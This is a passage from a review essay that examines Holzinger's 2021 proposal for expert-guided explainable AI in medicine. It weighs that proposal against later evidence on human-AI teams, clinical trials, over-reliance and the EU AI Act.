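The algorithm stores the path "blood pressure, cholesterol" and repeats the procedure. With another neighbour, aged 55, it might swap age and then blood pressure, which gives a second path. The paths form a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are combinations of them. Blood pressure lies on both paths, so an expert can see that the model often depends on it.

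The next step condenses the forest into one tree. In this example, a single tree can reproduce the vote exactly. Its first split is whether blood pressure is above 140. If it is, the patient is at high risk if either cholesterol or age is also above its limit. If it is not, the patient is at high risk only if both cholesterol and age are above their limits. The expert studies this tree, changes the counterfactual graph and observes how the tree changes.

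Finally, the expert corrects the input graph, which is the set of links that a graph neural network uses. A cardiologist might add a link between age and blood pressure because arteries stiffen with age, or delete a link that makes no biological sense. Holzinger expects the earlier steps to suggest rules for such corrections but gives no example of one. This is the least developed part of the proposal. The links represent connections in the body, which an expert cannot infer from the paths because the paths show only which changes alter a prediction.

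Holzinger argues that borrowing values from real patients keeps the counterfactuals realistic, but realistic values may still form an unrealistic combination. For example, if the algorithm swaps a patient's sex before it swaps pregnancy status, it can produce a pregnant man. A path that makes someone seven years younger is also useless as advice. Holzinger requires that the whole path have a real chance of occurring in practice, but swapping values does not ensure this.

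### What a flipped prediction shows

Causation is the more serious difficulty. Suppose the invented hospital trains a model on who took the drug and who died, without recording how ill the patients were. A doctor asks what would happen if a patient had not taken the drug, and the predicted risk of death falls from 41 to 22 per cent. This correctly describes how the model's output changes with its input, but a doctor who used it to guide treatment would withhold a drug that saves lives.

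*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* notes that, in theory, researchers can test a counterfactual explanation by making the suggested change to the real object and checking whether its class changes. In medicine they rarely can, because nobody can reshape the cells in a patient's liver to see whether the disease goes away. A target trial could sometimes provide this check if the records include severity. Holzinger's proposal would have been stronger if he had used his causal tools to test which paths correspond to effects in patients.

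The same gap appears in the paper's conclusion, where Holzinger writes that explainability's most important contribution is "to clarify what is cause and what is effect". By his own definition, explainability only shows what contributed to a model's result. It can still help an expert find a false cause. Plass and colleagues mention a melanoma model whose predictions were associated with surgical markings on the skin. A heat map might show that the model responds to the ink, but the dermatologist has to supply the knowledge that ink does not cause cancer.

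### What the group built later

Two years later, Holzinger and several co-authors turned the idea into working software, CPATH, which they present in *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues, 2023). Unlike the 2021 sketch, CPATH shuffles one feature's values among all the patients in a dataset, then another's, until enough predictions have changed. The result describes the model's general behaviour. Explaining a single patient's prediction by exchanging values remains a suggestion in the paper's discussion.

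On diabetes data, shuffling blood glucose alone changed more than 20 per cent of predictions on average, while shuffling along a path through family history, glucose, body mass and age changed more than 40 per cent. A list of separate features would miss this kind of joint effect. In simulations where one feature's effect depended on another, CPATH's importance scores had an average correlation of 0.94 with the forest's own. But permutation importance, a much simpler method that shuffles one feature at a time, did about as well, at 0.94 to 0.95.

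Pfeifer and colleagues also used CPATH on gene activity in 981 breast cancer patients, with a network of known protein interactions to guide the paths. Only 118 of 10,000 paths changed enough predictions to count. The most important gene, LAT, predicted the cancer subtype no better than chance by itself, but LAT and its neighbours in the network did much better together. In simulations, such a network helped CPATH find the relevant features with shorter paths. With long paths, this expert knowledge hindered the search, because the guided version kept returning to the same nodes and did worse than the unguided one.

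Pfeifer and colleagues suggest the paths could help discover causal effects. They drew a diagram with arrows between the diabetes features, based on which features tend to appear together in successful paths. These arrows describe what changes the forest's output, so the problem with the drug applies to them too. None of the experiments tested whether doctors understood a model better with CPATH.

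*CLARUS* (2024) presents a prototype that lets experts correct the input graph, in this case a network of genes. They can add or delete nodes and links, then either see how the existing model's prediction responds or retrain the model. CLARUS comes closest to what Holzinger described in 2021.

Hausleitner, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative weighting in federated graph neural networks for disease classification*, extended the idea to several hospitals. Each model in a group uses a different part of a protein network. Experts give more weight to the parts they consider biologically relevant, and the software averages their weights without sharing patient data. The software also shows the new accuracy after every change, so an expert could raise the score by trial and error, without using any knowledge of biology. Hausleitner and colleagues describe the interface but report no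 test with experts.

All these tools for gene networks depend on explanations that pick out biologically meaningful parts. As recently as May 2026, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues wrote in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* that it was unclear how reliable post-hoc explanations are for finding molecular mechanisms.

### Power steering for the brain

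Holzinger ends the 2021 paper with a larger plan to combine logic-based knowledge, statistical learning and one or more people in a single system. The logical part would use ontologies, formal descriptions of concepts and their relations, such as which diseases affect which organs. He calls the result "a kind of 'power steering for the brain'". With power steering, the driver chooses the direction and the machine supplies the force. Holzinger wants machines to find patterns in data too complex for people, and people to contribute intuition and check whether the patterns make sense.

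The logical part of a hybrid system has a discouraging history. Holzinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that MYCIN, an early expert system for severe infections, could trace every step of its reasoning. Hospitals never used it routinely, perhaps because it wasn't integrated with their other systems and its knowledge base took so much work to maintain. A hybrid would bring back some of the maintenance work that statistical learning avoids.

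The effort may still be worthwhile. *SemFedXAI* adds medical ontologies to models trained across institutions and reports better explanations and predictions than conventional training of this kind. *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI* describes a less demanding approach, in which experts help to structure the data and shape the explanations while the algorithms stay as they are. Neither paper settles which should prevail when the ontology, the model and the doctor disagree, and Holzinger's plan also leaves this open.

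Holzinger assumes that people will make the system more robust. He calls them a "robust proxy" in decision making, although he concedes that they make mistakes. Yet he also cites a 2018 paper in which Elsayed and colleagues found that images altered to mislead computer models could also mislead people who saw them only briefly. This finding does little to weaken his claim in this context, because he is discussing who should decide which disturbances a model must withstand, and an expert can take time over that decision. It matters more for a radiologist hurrying through a long list of scans.

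### Rudin's case for glass boxes

Rudin would avoid much of this machinery by using models that people can follow from the start. She disputes that accuracy requires a black box, especially when the data have meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate.

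She also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which. Even an explanation that predicts the output correctly may give the wrong reason. For example, a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, may produce results that correlate with race. A simple imitation of the model could then give the false explanation that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black.

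If Holzinger's condensed tree reproduces the forest exactly, as in the invented example, a hospital can use the tree and discard the forest. If the tree only approximates the forest, an expert who studies the tree may be correcting mistakes that the forest does not make.

In January 2021 Holzinger replied that Rudin's advice was "not an option" because it would mean giving up the best-performing methods. For tables of patient data, this assumes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin disputes, and his own group had cited a counterexample in 2019. The reply is stronger for images. Plass and colleagues describe programs that predict genetic changes from the appearance of tissue, using information that pathologists cannot see. Nobody has a list of named features for building a simple model for that task. Rudin answers that designers can build some forms of interpretability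 into image models without losing accuracy.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Rudin's rule, as summarised in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), is that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The rule therefore allows a black box that really does perform best. Its weakness is the standard of proof, since a hospital can hardly prove that no comparable interpretable model exists. It would be more practical to require developers to build a serious interpretable alternative and publish the comparison, and Holzinger could accept that without giving up anything he needs.

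### Explanations of single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, have the same doubts about explanations but do not conclude that hospitals should avoid black boxes. They argue that current methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. They would rely instead on thorough testing, including at other hospitals. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in July 2021, also warns against requiring explanations of black boxes, because for now those explanations would be post-hoc.

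This challenges Holzinger more directly than Rudin does, because his interface is meant for such decisions. Plass and colleagues concede much of the criticism. They warn that an ambiguous explanation can reinforce what a doctor already believes. They also warn that developers can misuse explanations to win trust, by attributing a decision to an acceptable but irrelevant feature.

Testing can also miss problems. If surgeons at every test hospital mark suspicious moles with ink, a model that responds to ink will pass. Heat maps of many cases could expose the problem before any doctor uses the model. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection concerns decisions about individual patients, so it does not rule out this use by developers.

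For individual patients, the best reply is an example in Plass and colleagues' review. Pathologists estimate how fast a tumour is growing from the percentage of its cells that carry a protein called Ki-67. A program can mark each tumour cell it finds as positive or negative and calculate the percentage from those marks. The pathologist can compare the marks with the slide and, with a suitable interface, correct a mistake by clicking on the cell. A study can show that a program's output reliably indicates a disease even if nobody knows how the program works, so Plass and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that developers cannot use a black box to demonstrate the scientific validity that European rules require. But their Ki-67 example shows that an explanation of a single decision is useful only if the doctor can check it against the patient's own tissue.

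## 2022 to 2026: tests of experts working with AI, and Holzinger's later views

In 2021, Holzinger wrote that human experts can sometimes help, but he had little evidence on when. Researchers have since run enough experiments on people working with AI to look for a pattern.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

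Vaccaro and colleagues compared such different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower.

| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
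| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on tasks that involve choosing among options, as diagnosis mostly does.

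One set of experiments shows that whether people working with an AI outperform the AI alone can depend on how well they do the task themselves. The experiments used the same type of screen and an AI with the same accuracy, 73 per cent, for different tasks. People classifying images of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

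Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. A rough calculation, which assumes that people and AI make unrelated mistakes, fits this. On the hotel reviews, people and the AI would disagree in 48 per cent of cases. To reach 69 per cent accuracy overall, people would have had to settle about 60 per cent of those disagreements correctly, less than the 69 per cent they would have got right by always siding with the AI. On the birds, people would have settled about 86 per cent of disagreements correctly, far more than the 61 per cent they would have got right by always trusting themselves.

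Holzinger's "sometimes" is therefore most likely to hold when the expert is better than the machine, which will happen less often as models improve. This is only an average pattern, and results varied greatly between experiments. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI combination. Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better performer after seeing the scores, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance, and the higher of two noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

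The 106 experiments also tested little of what Holzinger had in mind. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. In his group's ant experiment, by contrast, the players gave hints to an algorithm, which produced the final route. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to settle whether that works better.

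Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). Where researchers had also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone, this time by a larger margin (g = −0.35). Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both comparisons. This is encouraging for Holzinger's idea of giving people and machines different jobs, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement.

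### Doctors with language models

Randomised trials with doctors show much the same pattern as *AutoAnalysis*, which covers many kinds of work. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In the first, Goh and colleagues found that doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their second trial, on patient care decisions, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a trial reported in 2026, Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

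Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give enough detail to show where accuracy is lost. They built CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and answered again.

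The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. By Holzinger's standard, the machine succeeded as an aid to the expert. But the study's counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by accepting all its suggestions.

That would be a poor rule for a clinic. The questions came from public test collections, which the underlying model may have seen in training, and there was no patient to examine. A doctor at the bedside may have information the program lacks. Still, the trials and the CORA study show that giving an expert the final decision does not guarantee a better result than the machine's.

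Results look better when doctors and machines both contribute diagnoses to a joint decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors with AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. This supports Holzinger's belief that people contribute something machines lack. It also suggests that an expert can help by giving a separate opinion, without understanding or correcting the model.

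### A division of labour in breast screening

The largest success so far is a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Normally two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the trial, the software assigned each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

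| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval was below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance, so they could conclude that the new method was not substantially worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the method also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

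This is the best evidence, in support of Holzinger's claim, that experts and AI can work well together on real patients. It cannot show how much the radiologists added, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. The software also let one expert do many readings that would otherwise have needed two, whereas Holzinger's proposals mostly call for more of the expert's time.

### Explanations and over-reliance

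Holzinger expected explanations to help experts recognise a machine's mistakes. For that to work, explanations have to increase people's willingness to accept correct advice more than their willingness to accept wrong advice. CORA's citations did not do this well.

| Doctor's judgement of the sources | Switched to CORA's right answer after a wrong one | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
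|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Doctors who thought a source supported CORA's answer were much more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. The numbers in the last column are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some doctors may have judged a source favourably because they already found the answer convincing. Still, the citations were a useful signal, since CORA was right 93 per cent of the time when most of the doctors judging a question saw support for its answer, and 66 per cent when they did not. The danger is that a doctor who checks a source and finds it persuasive has little reason left to doubt a wrong answer.

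Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations more directly in a randomised study, which *AI Consilium* also summarises. They gave clinicians written cases with advice from AI models, some of which were systematically biased. The biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

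The average effect of explanations is less clear. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. In their 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, perhaps because language models can write better explanations or because the experiments differed in other ways. Over-reliance can increase while average scores rise, because an explanation that makes people follow a mostly correct model will improve their accuracy even if they can no longer spot its errors.

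However, agreeing with a wrong model is not always over-reliance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI, in random order. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 477 corrected a mistake the pathologist had made without it, and only 32 were worse.

In 120 cases where the AI displayed a wrong prediction, 93 of the pathologists' final diagnoses, or 77.5 per cent, matched it. In 81 of those 93 cases the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong. The main problem was therefore that the tissue was hard for both the pathologists and the AI, rather than automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. An expert cannot serve as the "robust proxy" of the 2021 paper in cases that are too hard for the expert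 as well.

### Was explainability already mandatory?

Holzinger also argued for explanations on legal grounds. The 2021 paper treats explainability as already mandatory, which was only partly true in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The ruling partly supports Holzinger's claim because it interprets a rule that was in force when he wrote.

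But the GDPR's special protections mainly concern decisions based solely on automated processing, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A diagnosis that a doctor makes after considering a program's finding will usually fall outside them. The legal duty was therefore weakest in the arrangement Holzinger prefers, where an expert takes part in the decision. The European Commission's first proposal for an AI Act, also from 2021, contained no individual rights for people affected by AI systems, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes.

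The final AI Act includes a right to an explanation (*Article 86*) and comes much closer to Holzinger's demands, especially for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, on transparency, requires these systems to be clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its results only "where applicable", so the article does not ban black boxes or require a causal explanation. *Article 14* covers human oversight and *Article 15* covers robustness.

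| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | People can monitor, override and stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 15 | The system withstands errors, faults and attacks, including adversarial examples | December 2027 or August 2028 |
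| 86 | People whom a decision seriously affects can learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 |

The dates for the first three articles depend on the type of system. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the rules apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products regulated by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules in summer 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Guidance from before the change, such as *The EU AI Act* by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), gives August 2026 as the deadline for hospitals.

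According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. Article 86 also covers only systems in Annex III. Software that reads scans is usually regulated as a medical device, which falls under Annex I, so many patients whose diagnosis involved AI will not have this right even in 2028. Explainability is still not generally mandatory for medical AI in Europe, more than five years after Holzinger called it mandatory.

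Article 14 of the Act requires developers to enable users to remain aware of automation bias. A weakness of this approach, which the CORA study illustrates, is that a doctor can know about the bias and still find a misleading source convincing. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A hospital would learn more by testing whether its own doctors catch the errors its software makes.

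### Control, oversight and scientific laws

Holzinger's confidence in oversight has weakened. *Controllable AI* (Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues, August 2023), which he co-authored, offers control as an alternative to trustworthiness for complex systems, though its subtitle puts the proposal as a question. Control is a less demanding goal than the understanding he had asked for in 2021, because a hospital can withdraw a failing program without knowing why it fails. But someone still has to notice the failure, and the lung trial suggests that a specialist looking at one case at a time often won't.

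Holzinger continued his earlier programme. Researchr's *cdmake 2023* (2023) lists a conference paper he led on bringing human experts and medical knowledge into explainable models trained across institutions.

*Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, a 2024 editorial in *New Biotechnology*, concludes that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, because large neural networks and generative AI have become too complex for people to understand fully. It adds that collaboration between people and AI, together with trustworthy design, should still preserve accountability and safety. This is a change from 2021, when Holzinger counted on experts to make systems more robust. Partial oversight can still work well, as the breast-screening trial shows.

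His criticism of statistical learning has changed much less. *Research Frontiers in Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction*, an agenda he published with colleagues in December 2025, describes modern machine learning as still largely pattern-driven and lacking causal understanding. It repeats the 2021 complaints about changing data and limited interpretability, and again recommends hybrid methods.

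The explicit knowledge in these hybrids now comes partly from physics. A physics-informed neural network adds a penalty for breaking a scientific law to the usual loss:

total loss = L_data + λ × L_law

L_data measures how far the predictions are from the observations, L_law measures how badly they violate the law, and λ sets how much the violation counts. Suppose 100 millimetres of rain fall on a forest, and a model predicts that 70 will run off and 50 will evaporate, with no change in the water stored in the soil. That is 20 millimetres more than fell. If L_law is the square of the excess and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 20² = 40. Training can apply this penalty even where nobody has measured the runoff, so the model needs less data and is less likely to make impossible predictions under new conditions.

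This adds knowledge more precisely than asking an expert to edit a graph, and it doesn't depend on the expert's attention while the model is running. It suits forestry and climate science, where such laws exist, better than much of medicine. No conservation law determines which patient will benefit from a drug, so for many clinical questions Holzinger would still need trials or experts for causal knowledge.

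The agenda also includes reliable estimates of uncertainty, so that users can tell when to trust a prediction, a skill people lacked with the hotel reviews. But the 2024 meta-analysis found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results, so well-calibrated estimates may not be enough. They may be more useful for deciding which cases a person should see at all, much as the Swedish software selected mammograms for a second reader.

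Human oversight is still one of the agenda's goals, but AI has a larger role than it did in Holzinger's 2021 paper. There he compared AI to power steering, with a person choosing the direction. The agenda describes future AI as "a new member of your research lab" and an active participant in creating knowledge.
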